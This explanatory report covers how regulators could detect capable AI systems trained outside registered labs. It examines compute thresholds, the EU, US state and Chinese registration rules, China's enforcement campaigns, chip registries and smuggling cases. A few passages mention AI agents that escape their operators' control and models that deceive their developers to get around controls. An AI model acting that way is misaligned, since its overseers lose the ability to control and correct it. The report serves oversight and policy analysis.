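# How a regulator could detect capable AI systems built outside registered labs

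## What is an unregistered AI system, and who has to register today?

An unregistered AI system is an AI model or service that its developer has not declared to an authority that requires a declaration, or that would require one if its rules covered the system. Rules on the most capable models depend on developers coming forward. A company works out that a law covers it, tells the authority, and then publishes safety plans, assesses its models and reports accidents. If a developer never comes forward, the authority does not know whom to ask for these things.

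Some unregistered developers are breaking a duty to declare. Others have no such duty because their model falls below a size limit, they earn too little, or they never offer the model to the public. Under the laws as of late 2026, a developer can legally build a very capable system and remain unregistered.

### Training runs and how to measure them

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training the model. Software feeds the model examples, compares its output with the desired output and adjusts the numbers slightly, over and over. A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially changes one. After the first run, developers often change the model through fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) or reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results), and those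 computations count as training runs too.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. These totals are large, so people write them as powers of ten. The number 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as large.

Developers train large models on specialised chips. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, serves as a common yardstick, and an H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one such chip, so that analysts can compare clusters of different hardware. At its rated peak an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Suppose a developer gets 40% of that in practice, or 4 × 10^14. The length of a run in days is then

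FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400).

With 10,000 H100s, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 29 days and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 290 days. A run of 10^23 FLOP takes about 29 days with only 100 H100s.

A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a legal duty applies. Legislators like the measure because developers know early how much compute they will use. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of part of the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, explains that training takes planning and that developers allocate the compute before they start. Legislators use compute as a proxy for capability, and it becomes a worse proxy as developers learn to get the same capability from less compute.

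Developers also calculate for themselves whether they meet the threshold. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from November 2026, advises companies to write an internal memorandum recording their computing assumptions, their revenue and any exceptions they rely on. A company that concludes it falls below the threshold keeps the memorandum in its own files.

### Four ways out of a regulator's sight

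The most dramatic possibility is a large training run in a hidden data centre, one whose existence or purpose is concealed from the regulator. The developer would have to hide a building, thousands of chips and a large electricity supply, probably for months. A government might do this, or a company with a government's help.

Unreported work takes much less effort in a place the regulator already knows. A developer can rent machines from a cloud company, or a registered developer can add an undeclared run between its declared ones. The regulator may know the data centre's address and even how many chips it has, but still not know that one customer is training a frontier model (a model at or near the limit of current ability).

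A developer can also keep the training run small, or use distributed training, which splits the run across chips at several networked sites so that no single site looks large. Or the developer can start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The model's original developer has already used most of the compute needed, and the newcomer supplies only the rest.

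The remaining possibility is an AI agent that could keep running after its operator has lost control of it, abandoned it or disappeared. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out long tasks such as running code or buying services. Registration law does not readily cover this case because its duties fall on persons. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "person" broadly, from individuals and partnerships to groups acting in concert, but the definition does not include software without an owner. New York's legislators did foresee a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but they treat it as a risk that the developer must manage, which requires a developer whom the state can find.

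These situations can overlap. For example, someone might copy an open-weight model to rented machines, train it further there and let it run unattended. The situations still require different searches, because a satellite image that shows a new building cannot show a small job on a cloud account.

### What the laws require

The EU has the lowest threshold for notification. Its AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable or influential ones, and presumes that a model is in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 52*, an official copy of the law as amended up to 27 July 2026, requires providers, regardless of revenue, to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. The notice can therefore be due before training ends. The provider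 may argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class.

A lower threshold determines whether a model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets it at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of such models must provide documentation and have a copyright policy, but they don't have to notify the Commission unless the model also presents systemic risk. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Providers whose models were on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

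California set its threshold ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), signed on 29 September 2025 and in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes integer operations as well as FLOP, and it covers later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer".

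Most of the duties in SB 53 fall on large developers, which must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A smaller frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a model, and report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so a model used only internally needs no transparency report. SB 53 doesn't create a register, so California learns that a frontier developer exists when the developer publishes or sends something, or when somebody else reports it.

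New York has created a register, which California lacks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and, for large developers, $500 million. Under section 1428, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the office's costs. Because the duty covers development, a large developer must file even if it never releases its model.

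New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported. DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, runs the scheme and will publish the names of companies that have filed. Each company's statement gives its names and addresses, its significant owners and three contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. Section 1428 lets the office ask for more, but the items the section lists do not include models, training runs or data centres. New York will therefore have a register of companies, whereas the EU's notices concern individual models. New York's register would not reveal an unreported training run by a company already on it.

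The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts Empire AI, a state-backed research computing consortium, and academic research at the state's accredited universities. One clause of section 1428 penalizes "any person" who runs a "large frontier model" without a filing, but the Act defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The clause probably means a large developer's model, since it refers to the filing "as required by this section", but the drafting leaves some room for dispute.

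Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, had passed both chambers by 29 May 2026, when LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records it as enrolled. It takes effect at the start of 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes "registration-style disclosures" similar to New York's, under which large frontier developers must name responsible contacts and pay towards the cost of the regime. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. An auditor might well notice an undeclared model inside a registered company, but no auditor visits a company that never registered.

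In China, the duty to register depends on the service being offered. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing from anyone who offers the public a generative service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people. The Measures contain no compute threshold or revenue test, so a small company with a modest chatbot may have to file. They do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Chinese authorities have searched for services that skipped the filing, and those searches are the closest thing to practical experience in detecting unregistered AI systems.

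None of the American state laws requires a developer to get permission before training, which is what a licence would do, with the authority able to refuse. New York's wording, "no large frontier developer may", comes closest, but section 1428 contains no approval step. A company complies by filing a truthful statement and paying. The EU's notification is not a permit either. China's filing works more like one in practice, since officials review a service before it opens to the public, but it governs the launch and not the training.

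Full licensing of frontier developers exists only in proposals. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime under an independent oversight body in 2023, but Congress has not enacted it. Even California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would not have required a licence. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have required developers to have safety protocols and a way to shut down the model before training began, and would have created a state board to oversee the work.

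### One developer under five regimes

A hypothetical company has thirty employees, generous investors and $2 million in annual revenue. It trains a language model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 5,000 H100s just under four months on the assumptions above. Its staff use the model to write software and run experiments, but the company never sells it or shows it to anyone else. Whom does the company have to tell about the model?

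| Regime | What triggers a declaration | Revenue test | Start | Whom this company must tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP | None | 2 August 2025 | The Commission, if the Act reaches in-house models |
| California SB 53 | No register; reporting duties above 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for internal-use summaries | January 2026 | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developer with a model above 10^26 operations | Over $500 million | 1 January 2027 | Nobody |
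| Illinois SB 315 | Status as a large frontier developer | Through the "large" tier | Start of 2027 | Nobody |
| China's Interim Measures | Public generative service able to shape opinion | None | 15 August 2023 | Nobody |

The Illinois entry assumes that the state's two tiers have roughly the same thresholds as California's and New York's, as the law firms' comparisons suggest.

Size explains only part of the result. Suppose the company trains a model with ten times the compute, 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It becomes a frontier developer in California and, if it operates there, in New York, but its revenue keeps it out of the large tier. It must issue a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which it never does. It must file an incident report only after a critical safety incident, which in both states usually means that somebody has died or been injured, or that a catastrophic risk has materialized.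 The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Until such an incident occurs, neither state receives a report from the company, even though its model used twice the compute that legislators set as their threshold.

A company with $600 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would still not have to report to the American states. New York's filing duty and the quarterly summaries apply only to companies that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds. Revenue means sales, so a laboratory that has raised several billion dollars from investors but sold nothing counts as small.

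The American definitions also leave a gap for open-weight models. California and New York both define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Someone who downloads a model that another company trained with 10^26 operations, and then adds a small amount of training, has not personally used that much compute. On the natural reading of the text, that person is not a frontier developer, however capable the resulting model is. California's legislators recorded a related concern in SB 53, that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

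### Whether the EU Act reaches a model that nobody releases

Whether the thirty-person company has to register depends on the EU's AI Act, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to it. Article 2(1), as reproduced in the legal database ETO AGORA, covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", wherever they are based. A company that keeps its model to itself has not placed it on the market in the ordinary sense of the words.

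*Are you a GPAI model provider*, by the law firm Weil, says the EU AI Act generally does not apply to purely internal models if they are not essential for a product or service and do not affect the rights of individuals. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, adds that a model used for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market falls outside the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) and outside the Act's scope under Article 2(8).

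The contrary argument also rests on recital 97, the passage of the preamble that supplies Weil's two conditions. After exempting internal processes, the recital states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", in the copy that Mishcon de Reya publishes. The European Commission's question-and-answer document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), likewise states that the exemption for internal use does not extend to systemic-risk models. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the company's model is presumed to be in that class, so on this reading it does not qualify for the exemption.

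That still leaves the words "placing on the market". *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines four ways of bringing internal use under Article 2(1), along with the objections to them. One argument starts with a company that builds a coding tool around its model, creating an AI system, and uses the tool in the Union. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and that system is put into service. On this argument, the notification duty applies even if nobody outside the company has used the model.

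Every step has a weak point. The "always" and the rule about a provider's own system both come from a recital, and recitals guide the reading of a law's articles but cannot override them. Article 52 applies to "the provider", and the Act's definition of a provider again involves placing a model on the market or putting a system into service. A company still testing its model therefore has a fairly strong argument that it is not yet a provider.

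The research exceptions cause even more trouble, and Pistillo gave particular attention to the one for scientific research and development. A company that uses its model only to do AI research might claim that all of its use is research. The exception could then cover autonomous AI research, which Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes as one of the most consequential uses a developer can make of a model it keeps in-house.

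The argument for coverage is strong once employees rely on the model for ordinary work. It is stronger if the company sells software that the model helps to write, because the model then starts to look essential to a product and fails even Weil's test. It is weakest during training and early testing, when a regulator would most like to hear about the model. A cautious company in Munich would notify the Commission, because the Commission enforces these rules and has published its view of them. The same company in Texas, using its model only there, would have no link to the Union on either reading and could lawfully tell nobody.

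Under Article 52, if the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that the Act covers but nobody has reported, it may designate the model on its own initiative. A qualified alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also lead to a designation. The article does not specify how the Commission or the panel would learn of such a model.

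## What has China found by searching for unregistered AI services?

China's internet regulator has used national campaigns in 2025 and 2026 to search the open market for AI services that skipped their required filing. By early July 2026, the second campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products. That total covers several kinds of offence, and the regulator's statement gives no separate figure for products that lacked a filing.

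### How filing works

The procedure depends on whose model the service uses. A company that offers its own model to the public files the service with the national regulator, applying through the regulator's local office. A company whose app only calls an already filed model, typically through an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another), registers the app with the local office instead. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated 20 November, counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications as of 31 October. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) points out that neither figure is a count of models or companies.

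Filing takes more work than registration. According to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a legal commentary, a provider filing a service usually has to explain where the model came from, what data trained it, what the service can do and how the provider controls risks and content. A provider registering an app mainly has to state who runs it, which filed model it calls and what it offers. By early 2026, after city officials had started guiding companies through the process one at a time, a filing in Beijing took two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

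A company normally has to file if it puts an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers and offers it to the public under its own name. China's rules can therefore reach a company that the American definitions miss because it did not do the original training. It is less clear what happens when a company fine-tunes a model that is already on the list, because no published rule sets how much fine-tuning turns an app into a new service. Mondaq suggests looking at whether the weights changed, whether the model's abilities changed substantially and whether the company now controls the model independently.

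Services that run on the user's own device must also register. In July the regulator listed seven registered services that run on phones, including Apple's, Samsung's and Huawei's, according to Yesky's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案*.

Once an app is live, its provider must show the name of the model and its filing or registration number, either prominently in the app or on the product page. An inspector searching for unregistered services can look for this number and check it against the published list.

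### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The regulator launched the earlier campaign on 30 April 2025 and planned to run it for three months, according to the blog post *China Launches Special Campaign*. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of the year, says the first phase targeted the supply of AI tools, including unfiled models and the goods and tutorials that promoted banned tools. The second phase targeted uses of AI such as spreading rumours and impersonating others.

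In June 2025 the regulator announced that it had addressed problems with over 3,500 products. CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* lists mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one), web applications and AI agents among them. Many of these "agents" were probably custom chatbots, each with its own profile and cover picture, rather than programs that carry out long tasks. Chinese consumer platforms use the word for both.

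Shanghai published a rare count of registration cases. TechNode reported that three services there were penalized after failing to meet registration requirements. In the same period, platforms in the city took down about 2,700 agents and removed more than 820,000 posts. Shanghai and the national regulator probably counted agents differently, since otherwise the city would account for over three quarters of the national total of 3,500 products. That is a reason not to rely on small differences between these figures.

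The 2026 campaign began at the end of April and was due to last four months. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists seven targets for the campaign's first phase. The first was missing filings and registrations, followed by weak content filtering, unsafe training data, data poisoning (planting material in training data to distort a model's output), missing labels on AI-generated content, illegal uses of AI, and poor safety management of open-source models. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) carries the full text of the regulator's 6 July statement on the results. Besides the 14,000 products, the authorities took down more than 1,300 product listings and nine open-source datasets.

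The second phase moved on to content, including false information, violent or vulgar material and harm to children. Xinhua published the results on 2 September in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

| Phase | AI products dealt with | Items of content removed | Accounts penalised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first phase | Over 3,500 | Over 960,000 | Over 3,700 | CGTN |
| 2026, first phase | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 | Xinhua |
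| 2026, second phase | Over 2,400 | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 | Xinhua |

The regulator said it had "dealt with" (*chuzhi*) the 14,000 products in the first phase. It used a different verb, "taken down", for the listings and datasets, so some of the products may still be on the market after their providers corrected something. English reports can make the result sound more drastic than it was. Global Times, for example, wrote that the authorities had "removed" the products.

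### How the authorities search

The July statement describes Beijing's method as a combination of platform self-inspection, routine patrols, technical screening and the checking of tips.

In self-inspection, the regulator tells large platforms to search their own sites. In 2025 Shanghai's office did this with 15 platforms, including the social network Xiaohongshu, the video site Bilibili and the retailer PDD. The platforms looked for unfiled AI products and for advertisements and tutorials promoting them. A platform has a complete list of the agents and shops it hosts and usually knows who opened each account, so it can search far more thoroughly than an outsider. Searching advertisements also helps find services hosted elsewhere, because sellers have to tell customers where to find them.

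In routine patrols, officials search the market themselves. Guangdong's office first screens it with software, then has people review the results. It also inspects companies on site and summons them for interviews. The statement does not explain how the software works or whether it can detect a missing filing. The company tools it mentions, such as Alibaba's digital fingerprints and keyword filters, detect banned content.

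The regulator collects tips from the public through a national complaints section for AI offences, which it opened when the 2026 campaign began. Jiangsu added a provincial section for five kinds of violation, including data poisoning and missing labels. Officials check each report before acting on it. Complaints probably work better for offensive output than for missing filings, because users see the output but have little reason to look up a filing number.

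App stores offer a more direct check because they can ask every developer for a filing number before an app reaches users. A store should also check that the number belongs to the model the app uses, since a developer could copy a competitor's. Huawei added a special review of filings and labels to its store during the first phase. In the second phase, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo re-tested samples of the apps already in their stores, because a developer can add a chatbot to an approved app in a later update. None of these checks covers services that people use through a website.

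Mondaq describes a typical case involving an unnamed company. The company had added a question-and-answer feature to its product using another supplier's model, assuming that the supplier's filing for the model also covered the feature. Inspectors from the local office disagreed and told the company to complete the procedure. The company was easy to find because it had misread the rule and wasn't hiding anything. A developer trying to avoid the regulator could stay out of the app stores, not advertise, and admit users only by invitation.

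### What the totals count

The published totals don't show how many unregistered services the campaigns found. The July statement gives a total of 14,000 products without breaking it down by offence. The September statement describes seven types of case, but they all concern content or the conduct of accounts and products, such as fake disaster footage and agents that produced sexual material, rather than missing filings.

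Shanghai's three penalties are a minimum for one city in 2025. Some of the 2,700 agents that platforms removed there may also have been unregistered, and platforms can delete an agent without officials penalising its maker. Mondaq's review of 2025 found that administrative penalties across the country mainly concerned content safety and missing filings or registrations. Officials evidently punish missing filings regularly, but such cases could make up a large or small share of the 14,000.

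The campaign's first phase dealt with 14,000 products, more than seven times the 1,843 filed services and registered applications on the official lists at the end of August 2026. This does not mean that China has seven unregistered services for every registered one, because a registered app with poor labelling counts towards the 14,000, and so may each of the hundreds of custom chatbots on a single platform.

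The figures also come from the authority that ran the campaign, and they leave out the services it missed. Calculating a detection rate requires the total number of services that should have filed, which nobody has published. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in those six months, but many may sell to businesses, build internal tools or never launch anything.

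A regulator could estimate how many services it missed by comparing two separate searches. Suppose patrols find 200 unfiled services and complaints lead to 100, with 40 found both ways. Complaints then led to 20% of the services that patrols found. If they also led to 20% of all unfiled services, the total is about 100 ÷ 0.2 = 500. The two searches together found 260, so about 240 remain unfound. This method assumes that the searches are independent, but services hidden from patrols will usually attract few complaints too, so the true number would probably be higher. Beijing already collects both kinds of lead and could make this estimate, but the campaign statements don't include one.

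There is better evidence that the 2026 campaign, which started on 30 April, persuaded providers to come forward. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 435 registered applications at the end of 2025. Comparing that figure with later official counts shows that local offices registered about 24 applications a month from January to April 2026, 50 a month from May to August, and 112 a month in September and October. Filings of full services roughly doubled after April, from 30 a month to more than 60. The market was also growing, but the number of new companies rose by only 28% in a year, while monthly registrations more than quadrupled within 2026. The threat of a search may have added more services to the register than the search itself did, although offices clearing a backlog, or existing companies adding AI features, could account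 for some of the rise.

### Why a capable private model would not turn up

Each step of the search works only if the service is visible to the public. Inspectors need an app they can open, platforms need a listing or an advertisement to check, and complaints come from users. The hypothetical thirty-person company has none of these, and it would have no duty to file in China anyway. The campaigns therefore provide no evidence of how many private models like its own exist there.

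Inspectors also learn little from the search about how capable the services are. They check for a filing number, a label and acceptable content, and a simple companion chatbot can fail all three. Measuring what a model can do takes separate tests. Many unregistered apps may just call a model that the regulator has already listed. An app matters more to a regulator worried about capability if its developer cannot name a filed model behind it, because somebody must then be running an unfiled one. That model may have been downloaded, or the authorities may never have seen it, but investigators can question the company behind the app.

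Regulators in Europe and the United States would have trouble copying the method, even with help from app stores. In China, a public chatbot with no filing number is suspicious in itself because the filing duty covers so many public services. Most AI apps lawfully appear on neither the EU's list nor New York's because of the compute thresholds. An app store reviewer in Brussels who found no notification for a model would still have to find out how much compute was used to train it, which the app would not show.

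## Can a regulator trace the chips?

A developer that keeps its model from the public still needs chips to train it. The hypothetical thirty-person company used 5,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, lists one batch of 5,600 H100s at a manufacturer's price of $140 million, or $25,000 each. At that price, the company's chips cost about $125 million, and the supplier has an invoice. A regulator that could see the invoice and follow the chips afterwards would learn about the company without waiting for it to come forward.

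### Few companies make the parts

Training an AI system takes advanced chips, which come from a handful of suppliers. It also takes data, software and skilled people, but data and software are easy to copy and people can work anywhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of ways to enforce AI treaties, lists the narrowest points in the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it working.

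China is building its own supply chain, and a registry run by the United States and its allies would miss the chips it produces. So far the output is small. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and still puts the company's output at only about 5% of Nvidia's in computing power. On similarly generous assumptions, the share falls to 2% in 2027. But Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that manufacturing will not stay as concentrated as it is now indefinitely, and that some of the controls that depend on this concentration need years of development.

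### How a chip registry would work

Chip registries of this kind are still proposals. Seven of the eight sets of treaty measures that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations. One of them is the agreement drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. Its monitoring would start at a cluster equivalent to just 16 H100s. The proposals differ in detail, but a working registry would need roughly these steps:

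1. The factory reports how many processors each batch yields and gives each one an identity. A secret cryptographic key inside the chip is better than a printed serial number, which anyone can copy.
2. The packaging and testing plants report which processors passed and which failed. The registry checks this against deliveries of memory. If a plant received enough memory for 100,000 processors and declared 90,000, it has some explaining to do.
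3. Server makers and distributors record each sale, including who controls the buyer, because the buyer may be a front company.
4. The buyer declares the building where it has installed the chips, and inspectors visit.
5. When chips move or change hands, the seller and the new owner both report it. Koopmanschap and Barten would add a presumption against any transfer to a place outside the monitoring system.
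6. When a chip fails, the owner returns it or destroys it in front of a witness. Without this step, reporting working chips as broken would be an easy way to get them off the books.

Inspectors could check a random sample of the registered chips rather than all of them. Suppose 5% of the chips registered at a site are missing. If an inspector picks 60 entries at random from the register and asks to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also proposes that inspectors install security cameras so that the chips they counted stay where they are.

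A registry that starts with the factory covers only new chips. The millions already sold would be added only if their owners declared them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips could work even for small quantities, because each chip has a record from the start and, in the worst case, governments could halt production. But their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are most of the difficulty for a single country's regulator. California cannot order TSMC to report its output. The analysis also leaves out consumer graphics chips, which a determined developer might use instead.

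If the thirty-person company had bought its 5,000 chips, a registry would show the company's name and the address of the building. If it had rented them, the registry would show only the cloud company, and the regulator would need some way to check the cloud company's customers.

### A million chips unaccounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many frontier AI chips are unaccounted for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them smaller known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that researchers could trace much of this remainder too, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for", which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

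The missing million "chips" are probably H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites Epoch AI's world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's smuggling study implies a total of about 22 million, since it equates 660,000 H100-equivalents with roughly 3% of the world's stock. An inspector counts physical devices, and the missing million could be as few as 400,000 of them if they are Nvidia's newer B200 chips, each of which counts as about two and a half H100s, judging from the cases in that study.

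The bound depends on the final step, from 4.5 million to one million, which is a judgement about what further research would find. The bound is also very high. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, a million H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days. The thirty-person company's 5,000 chips would be 0.5% of the missing million, and far less than the rounding in the figure of 20.2 million. A regulator could use global accounting of this kind to estimate the maximum size of a secret project, but not to find a company this small.

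Tracing a chip to the company that owns it also doesn't establish where the chip is, whether the company still has it, who is renting it or what it is computing. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the 20.2 million, but it looked only for large sites that it could verify from public sources.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, illustrates the gap. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. A list of owners could credit Megaspeed with all 136,000. Nobody has publicly established what happened to the roughly 50,000 that Nvidia did not catalogue, and Epoch AI's low estimate is that none of them reached China. If a known owner can lose track of that many processors, or pass them on, a hidden cluster could include chips from the 15.7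 million with known owners as well as from the missing million.

### Could two governments locate 98.5% of chips?

The AI Futures Project is much more optimistic in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI development. It estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that most chips sit in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and that investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, report that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare.

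This estimate is compatible with Epoch AI's 78%, which is the share outsiders have managed to trace, mostly without access to private records. The 98.5% is a forecast of what two superpowers could trace if they had access to suppliers' records and auditors on site. A regulator in Brussels or Albany today has a level of access much closer to Epoch AI's.

The remaining 1.5% allows for deliberate cheating. In its supplement on covert projects, the AI Futures Project estimates the share of the world's AI compute that China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4%, assuming that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and does so competently, and that the United States competently carries out its side of the plan. The 1.5% allowance is therefore close to the pessimistic end of the range.

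The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so these small percentages amount to between 200,000 and 2.8 million. The project's median was about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that somebody discovers the covert project later. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000.

The paper predicts slow progress for a project of that size, which would have about 0.25% of the world's compute. Alexander reports the paper's calculation that even a project with the full 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. That may be good enough for a treaty meant to stop one superpower from overtaking the other, but it isn't for a regulator enforcing a compute threshold, because 500,000 H100-equivalents could pass 10^26 FLOP in about six days.

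The project's team members report that they had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and that substantial uncertainty remains. They are very confident of ruling out a covert project by 2040, partly because they expect better lie detectors and monitoring technology by then. Without those tools, they still think discovery is very likely, but they are less sure.

One commenter on the scenario objected that a covert project with no new supply of AI chips would gradually run down, guessing that most chips break after about five years. The same commenter guessed that spies would have over a 70% chance of finding the project. If chips do wear out that fast, a hidden operator has to keep buying them, and each purchase gives investigators another chance to find the project.

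### Smuggling as a test of tracing

US export controls provide better evidence of how tracing works against people trying to defeat it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have been getting around the restrictions. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early study, found that smuggling was limited but might grow, and it did. Ansari points out that export controls depend on somebody being able to check who uses a chip after the sale and whether it has passed through a third country, but provide no means of checking.

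Epoch AI added up the public allegations of diverted or missing chips through the end of 2025 and reached about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of that computing power.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | About 80,000 | About 141,000 | US indictment |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 | About 111,000 | Press investigation |
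| "William", a broker | 2,400 | 2,400 | Press investigation |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Criminal case with a plea deal |

Supermicro builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors accuse several of its employees of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware to a company that passed it on to China. According to the indictment, this intermediary had no capacity to store or use the quantities it was buying. Step 4 of a registry should catch this, because the buyer would have to name a building large enough for the servers. The US export authorities put a hold on shipments to the intermediary, but the allegations became public only much later. Prosecutors explicitly claim in the indictment that $510 million of servers reached China, and other passages suggest they believe at least half of the $2.5 billion did. As with most of the cases, no court has yet tested the claims.

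The broker who called himself William placed a $120 million order, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff to check that the customer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI counts his 2,400 chips as diverted and leaves out attempts known to have failed, so the visit apparently didn't prevent the deal.

Investigators have also traced chips by starting with the buyers. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were worth $1.7 million and were bundled into much larger contracts, through companies without the proper credentials. Investigators can evidently find even very small purchases in procurement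 records, provided the buyer publishes its contracts.

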